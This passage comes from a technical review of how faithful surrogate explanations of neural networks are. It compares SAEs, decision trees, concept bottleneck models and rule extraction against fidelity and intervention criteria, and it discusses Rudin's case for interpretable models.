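One explanation for these results is that networks have stable parts and better tools will find them. Gorton's curve detectors support this, because a better tool revealed features that earlier work on individual filters had missed. The units that recur across models and become easier to interpret as the models grow also support it. The main evidence against it is that TopK SAEs reconstruct activations better than standard SAEs but are less stable. If better tools were approaching a single correct list of parts, one would expect stability to improve as well.

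Alternatively, networks may share subspaces in which the individual parts are partly a matter of choice. Li and colleagues' results support this for early layers, as do the better matches between networks with the same frozen blocks. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence against it, although their test can miss shared directions. Brown and colleagues' rotation experiment shows that this choice is limited.

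Paulo and Belrose instead regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model really uses. On this view, the method partly creates the parts. The differences between seeds support this view, as does the finding that the archetypal constraint greatly changed the dictionary's stability without changing the network.

Each of these explanations may be right for different layers. The clearest way to distinguish them is to apply different methods to the same network and the same method to retrained networks.

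| Comparison | If networks have stable parts | If only subspaces are stable | If the method creates the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different methods, same network | Similar parts | Different parts, similar subspaces | Different parts and subspaces |
| Same method, retrained networks | Similar parts | Different parts, similar subspaces | Similar only where the method imposes it |

The stability figures in *Archetypal SAE* compare each method only with itself, so they do not show whether different methods find the same parts. A test of whether two dictionaries share subspaces would have to compare small groups of entries, such as those active on rabbits. A full dictionary of 2,000 entries can span all 768 dimensions of DINOv2's activation space, and two dictionaries that both did so would share that space even if they had no parts in common.

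Two networks could use a part differently even if it responds similarly in both. To test this, researchers could remove the matching parts from both networks and compare how much the class scores fall. They could also train an archetypal SAE on a network with random weights. If the SAE's stability were still about 0.93, the constraint would be enough to explain it.

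## How faithful and how complete the surrogates are, compared

Surrogates of a CNN are designed to reproduce different things, so no single score can rank them. The next table compares the main methods. In the last column, an intervention means changing the network's activations or input and measuring the effect on its output.

| Method | Network explained | Nodes | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | Runs without the CNN? | Tested by intervention? |
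|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | Original, fine-tuned on one animal | Part patterns | Positions of parts | Class scores, textures, background | No | No |
| Tree of part contributions | Retrained with the filter loss | Decision modes | Class scores and part contributions | Lower layers, reasons for rejecting an image | No | Yes, by deleting filters |
| Soft decision tree | Original | Pixel weights over the whole image | Outputs, mixed with true labels | The network's internal steps | Yes | No |
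| Neural-backed tree | Usually retrained with the tree loss | Groups of classes | The last layer's decision | All earlier layers | No | No |
| ERIC and NeSyFOLD rules | Original, retrained in some versions | Filters, on or off | Predicted class | Strength and position of responses, lower layers | No | No |
| Visual Concept Connectome | Original | Concepts spread over a layer's filters | Influence between concepts and on the class score | Size of each influence | No | Nodes only |
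| Granular concept circuits | Original | Filters | Connections behind one prediction | Inhibition between filters | No | Nodes and edges |
| Exact ReLU tree | Original | On-off conditions of ReLU units | The whole computation | Nothing | Yes | Not needed |
| And-Or graph of interactions | Original | Groups of image regions | Scores for masked versions of one image | Everything inside the network | Yes, for those versions | Regions masked, nothing inside changed |

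Most of these methods start from features that the CNN has already computed. Only the soft tree and the exact tree can classify any image from its pixels. The soft tree replaces the CNN's internal steps with its own. The exact tree includes every one of the CNN's steps, which makes it too large to read.

The methods whose developers changed something inside the network each cover a small part of its behaviour. The tree of part contributions and the concept connectome describe one class at a time, and a granular circuit describes one image. The soft tree, the neural-backed tree and the filter rules explain choices between several classes, but their developers judged them mainly by accuracy or fidelity.

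### Close agreement can miss the network's advantage

*Faithful to What?* shows how a surrogate can match a network closely and still omit what made the network worth using. The paper fits a linear model g to the output of a network f that predicts a number instead of a class. It defines the linearity score as

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The score is 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs reproduces the network exactly. It is 0 if the weighted sum does no better than always guessing the network's average output.

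One network learned the curve y = x sin(x) between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network explained 98% of the variation in the data, a straight line explained none, and the linearity score was about zero. In this case, low fidelity correctly indicates that the surrogate is useless.

A network that predicted medical insurance costs had a linearity score of 0.92, meaning that its surrogate captured 92% of the variation in its output. The network explained 87% of the variation in costs, a linear model fitted directly to the data explained 78%, and the surrogate explained only 67%. The network's advantage over the linear model was 9 percentage points, about the same size as the 8% of output variation that the surrogate missed, so a surrogate can miss that entire advantage even when the score is 0.92.

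The surrogate did worse than the simple model because it also copied some of the network's mistakes. If both linear models were fitted by least squares and the test data resembled the training data, the 11-point gap between them comes entirely from linear patterns in the network's errors. Those errors amounted to only 13% of the variation, so a linear correction would have removed most of them. Well-trained networks don't usually have errors that are so easy to correct, so the gap might be smaller for a better network.

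These experiments used small networks on tables of numbers, but image surrogates can have the same problem. For example, Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree for digits had high fidelity to the CNN but only about half of the CNN's advantage over a tree trained on the labels alone.

Fidelity and faithfulness can also rank explanations differently. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding concepts such as blood vessels in photographs of the retina. They altered regions of each image and fitted a surrogate to the resulting changes in the concepts. Concepts from a segmentation model had the highest surrogate fidelity, with an R² of 0.85, but those from a vision-language model did better on faithfulness for vessels.

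### Concepts that predict well without meaning anything

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps a trained network fixed and converts its activations into scores for named concepts, such as "striped". A classifier trained on those scores alone then predicts the class. The method resembles NeSyFOLD, except that each concept is a weighted sum of activations instead of a single filter.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random weighted sums. On CIFAR-100, these gave about the same accuracy as an equal number of real concepts.

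Random concepts work because the classifier can recover the layer's activations from the concept scores. For example, if a layer has two activations, a and b, and two random concepts have the scores a + 2b and 3a − b, then scores of 8 and 3 mean that a is 2 and b is 3. A classifier that can recover the activations can do whatever the original network did with them, regardless of the concepts' names. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible when the activations vary in only m independent directions, there are at least m random concepts, and the network's last layer is linear.

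The researchers measured the problem using artificial images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, in 36 classes. They compared a trained classifier with a fixed one that applies the correct definitions. For example, the fixed classifier assigns "red striped square" only if the scores indicate that the object is red, striped and square.

| How the concepts were learned | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed classifier |
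|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different images, correct labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random errors in the labels | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The trained classifier's accuracy hardly varies, so one can't tell from it that the concepts in the second and last rows are almost useless. The last row's concept accuracy of 85% is also misleading, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that rarely finds anything is usually right.

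Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancelled out in training, but consistent errors became part of the concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose measuring how strongly the errors correlate with the network's activations. Grounding DINO was the best of three labelling models by this measure, even though it did worst with the fixed classifier. The correlation should be interpreted together with the number of errors, as their theory also implies.

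A fixed classifier, such as the hand-written rules that Padalkar and colleagues propose, would also be a good test for filter rules. NeSyFOLD learns which filters predict each class, so its accuracy doesn't show that the filters' names are right.

### Four conditions for a surrogate

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a stricter standard. They studied three models that use a table of labelled rows to label new ones without further training. For each, they proposed a simple rule that might reproduce its predictions. The rule for TabPFNv2 is a vote among the labelled rows, using the attention weights in layer 9. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the model's internal representations of each class and picks the class with the nearest average.

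They call a rule faithful if it meets four conditions:

- The rule's probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- The rule's accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
- Agreement between the two, corrected for chance, is at least 0.8.
- The rule survives an intervention that preserves only the components it names.

The correction for chance is Cohen's kappa,

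κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if the two models gave their answers independently, each with its usual frequencies. The wildlife surrogate described earlier agreed with its network on 95% of images. The network answered "background" for 90% of them and the surrogate for 95%, so c = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Kappa is then 0.09 / 0.14, or 0.64, which fails. A surrogate that always answered "background" would have a kappa of zero.

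Biloš and colleagues report that TabPFNv2's rule met the conditions on 40 of 49 datasets and TabICLv2's on 43. They judged that the rule for the third model, Mitra, failed because it was on average 4.5 points less accurate than the model. But in another of their comparisons, TabPFNv2's rule was 5.0 points behind its model, so it would have failed by the same standard. The correlation for TabPFNv2 also fell from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten, a decline that resembles NeSyFOLD's.

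Their main intervention on TabPFNv2 is also weaker than the fourth condition. They made all the attention weights in layer 9 equal, and accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, which shows that the weights are necessary. To show that the weights are sufficient, the researchers would have to keep them and remove the other components that might contribute. They acknowledge that later parts of the model may matter when there are many classes.

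The next table compares five CNN surrogates on the four conditions. The kappa values are estimates based on published accuracy or fidelity, assuming equal class sizes.

| Surrogate | Correlation of outputs | Accuracy within 3 points | Kappa of at least 0.8 | Only named components kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory graph | Has no class output | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not tested on the classifier |
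| Tree of part contributions, second level | Not reported | 7 of 9 cases | Not reported | Tested only by deletion |
| Soft decision tree | Not reported | Digits yes, letters no | Digits yes, letters uncertain | Names no CNN components |
| Neural-backed tree without retraining | Not reported | CIFAR-10 yes, CIFAR-100 no | CIFAR-10 yes, CIFAR-100 uncertain | Names no CNN components |
| NeSyFOLD rules | Has no probabilities | 0 of 7 datasets | 2 of 7 datasets | Not tested |

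None of the five has met all four conditions. An exact ReLU tree would meet them automatically, but only because it contains the whole network.

The conditions can also conflict. At its leaves, the tree of part contributions matches the estimated contribution of every filter, but its accuracy there is within 3 points of the CNN's in only one of the nine cases that Zhang and colleagues report.

Testing the fourth condition on NeSyFOLD would mean setting every filter that the rules don't mention to zero and running the rest of the CNN. If the CNN's answers hardly changed, the filters in the rules would be sufficient. For the explanatory graph, the test would mean keeping only the activations assigned to nodes. Replacing the other activations with their averages instead of zero would probably disrupt the CNN less.

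The soft tree identifies only areas of the image, so the best available test is to edit the image. For the node that separates 3s from 8s, researchers could gradually close a 3 with extra strokes and check whether the CNN and the tree switch to "8" at about the same point.

The circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found in a vision transformer come closest to meeting the fourth condition, since they still classified images of their own class when most of the network's other connections were replaced. The experiments did not test agreement across all classes, so the first three conditions remain open.

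Biloš and colleagues also applied each rule to the other models. On TabICLv2, TabPFNv2's vote was 39.5 points less accurate than the model itself, and TabICLv2's averaging rule lost 33.1 points on TabPFNv2. This control shows that each rule fits a particular model. If a set of ERIC rules worked equally well with filters from any road-scene network, it would probably describe the photographs more than the network.

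Even so, Biloš and colleagues write that their rules "are not claims about internal computation". They value the rules partly because they can be used to predict failures. For instance, if TabPFNv2 behaves like a weighted vote, changing the labels of the most heavily weighted rows should mislead it, and this happened when they tested it. ERIC's rule for desert roads similarly predicts that removing the trees from a picture of a forest road and leaving the grass should change the CNN's answer.

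### Equally good trees with different structures

Different decision trees can be equally faithful to the same network. For example, a decision tree can implement the rule "grass and no trees → desert road" by testing for grass first or for trees first. Both versions produce the same output for every image, so a filter's position at the root is weak evidence that the network relies on it most.

There are more surrogates to choose from when filters carry overlapping information. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for many models being about equally accurate while relying on different features. The same problem arises for fidelity when surrogates are fitted to the network's outputs instead of the true labels.

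Standard tree algorithms are also sensitive to small changes in the data because they choose one test at a time. If testing the grass filter at the root reproduces the network's answer on 901 of 1,000 training images, and testing the crowd filter does so on 900, changing two images could reverse the choice. The algorithm would then grow every lower branch from different groups of images.

Wan and colleagues' results show that the tree's structure can have little effect on accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a tree taken from WordNet, independently of the network, was only 0.45 points less accurate than one built from the network's weights. The difference was 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.0 on TinyImageNet, so accuracy can be used to rule out more trees when there are more classes.

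One remedy is to examine a whole set of good trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* discusses optimisation methods that explore such sets systematically. If every tree within one point of the best fidelity used the grass filter, that would be much better evidence than finding it in one tree. Growing trees on random samples of the images is a check that takes less computation.

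Different decision trees can each give a correct but incomplete explanation of the same CNN. For example, if either of two head filters is enough for the CNN to recognise a horse, one tree may use the first filter and another the second. Deleting each filter alone and then both together would reveal this redundancy.

### Images unlike the test set

Researchers usually measure fidelity on images from the same source as the training images, so their scores are weak evidence of how the surrogate will behave on other data. In one experiment, *Faithful to What?* trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes, then tested the network and its linear surrogate on the lowest and highest 10% as well.

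| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity fell sharply in the lowest group, even though the network's error hardly changed. In the highest group, fidelity did not change, but the network became so much worse that its surrogate was more accurate. The middle group's score did not predict either change.

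Filter rules could fail in a similar way because their thresholds come from the training images. Suppose photographs taken at dusk reduce every filter's norm by 30%. In the earlier street example, the crowd filter's norm would fall from 55 to 38.5, below its threshold of 40, and the rule for streets would no longer apply. The CNN might still classify the image as a street, because the relative strengths of its filters would be unchanged.

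Schmalwasser and colleagues describe a way to detect a shift without labelling the new images. They train a classifier to tell the old images from the new ones using the network's activations. If its error rate is ε, they estimate the difference between the two sets as 2(1 − 2ε). This is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance, and 1.8 if it is wrong 5% of the time. On their artificial images, the estimate correlated above 0.9 with the actual errors in the concepts. A large value would be a good reason to measure a surrogate's fidelity again before relying on it.

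### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) goes further, arguing that because explanations of black boxes are imperfectly faithful, developers should instead use models that people can understand directly when decisions seriously affect people.

She argues that a surrogate that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, while an imperfect one gives some wrong explanations. If one explanation in ten is wrong and users can't tell which, they have little reason to trust the others.

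The first half of the dilemma assumes that a perfect surrogate would be readable, but exact ReLU trees are not. As for the second half, users can run both models and ignore the explanation whenever the answers differ, though an explanation can still give the wrong reason when the answers match. An imperfect surrogate can still be useful if people know where it fails, but there is very little evidence of where most of the methods compared here fail.

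Rudin's example of a possibly wrong reason is an explanation of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether US defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history in ways the simple model could not represent. Race might then have improved the simple model's fit even if COMPAS depended on race only through its correlation with those factors.

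She also argues that giving up black boxes need not reduce accuracy. For data with meaningful features, such as age and number of past offences, simple models often do about as well as complex ones, and a short list of rules predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. More generally, when many different models are nearly as accurate as the best one (the Rashomon effect), there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

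That chance seems smaller for photographs, whose individual pixels mean very little. Wang and Paschke's trees, for example, became less accurate when their nodes had to use readable phrases. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with learned examples, such as a typical beak. Townsend and colleagues describe a network of this kind as trained to classify images in a human-like way. Such a network can be about as accurate as an ordinary CNN, but a CNN still computes the similarities, so a user can see which beak the network matched without knowing whether the match was based on the beak's shape, its colour or the leaves behind it.

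Rudin also argues that people can find and correct mistakes more easily in a model they understand. This is plausible for a short rule list, but a readable explanation does not always help. In one of Wan and colleagues' surveys, people preferred the tree's explanation to a saliency map even more often when the models' shared answer was wrong.

Her conclusion is limited to high-stakes decisions, and surrogates have other uses. Townsend and colleagues note that training a network to be explainable restricts the solutions it can find, which may make it harder to learn anything new by studying it. An investigator may also need to explain a medical classifier that a hospital has already used on thousands of patients. Replacing the classifier would help future patients but would not explain its past decisions. The investigator would still need to test any surrogate by intervening on the original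 classifier, since a wrong explanation could hide the fault that harmed someone.
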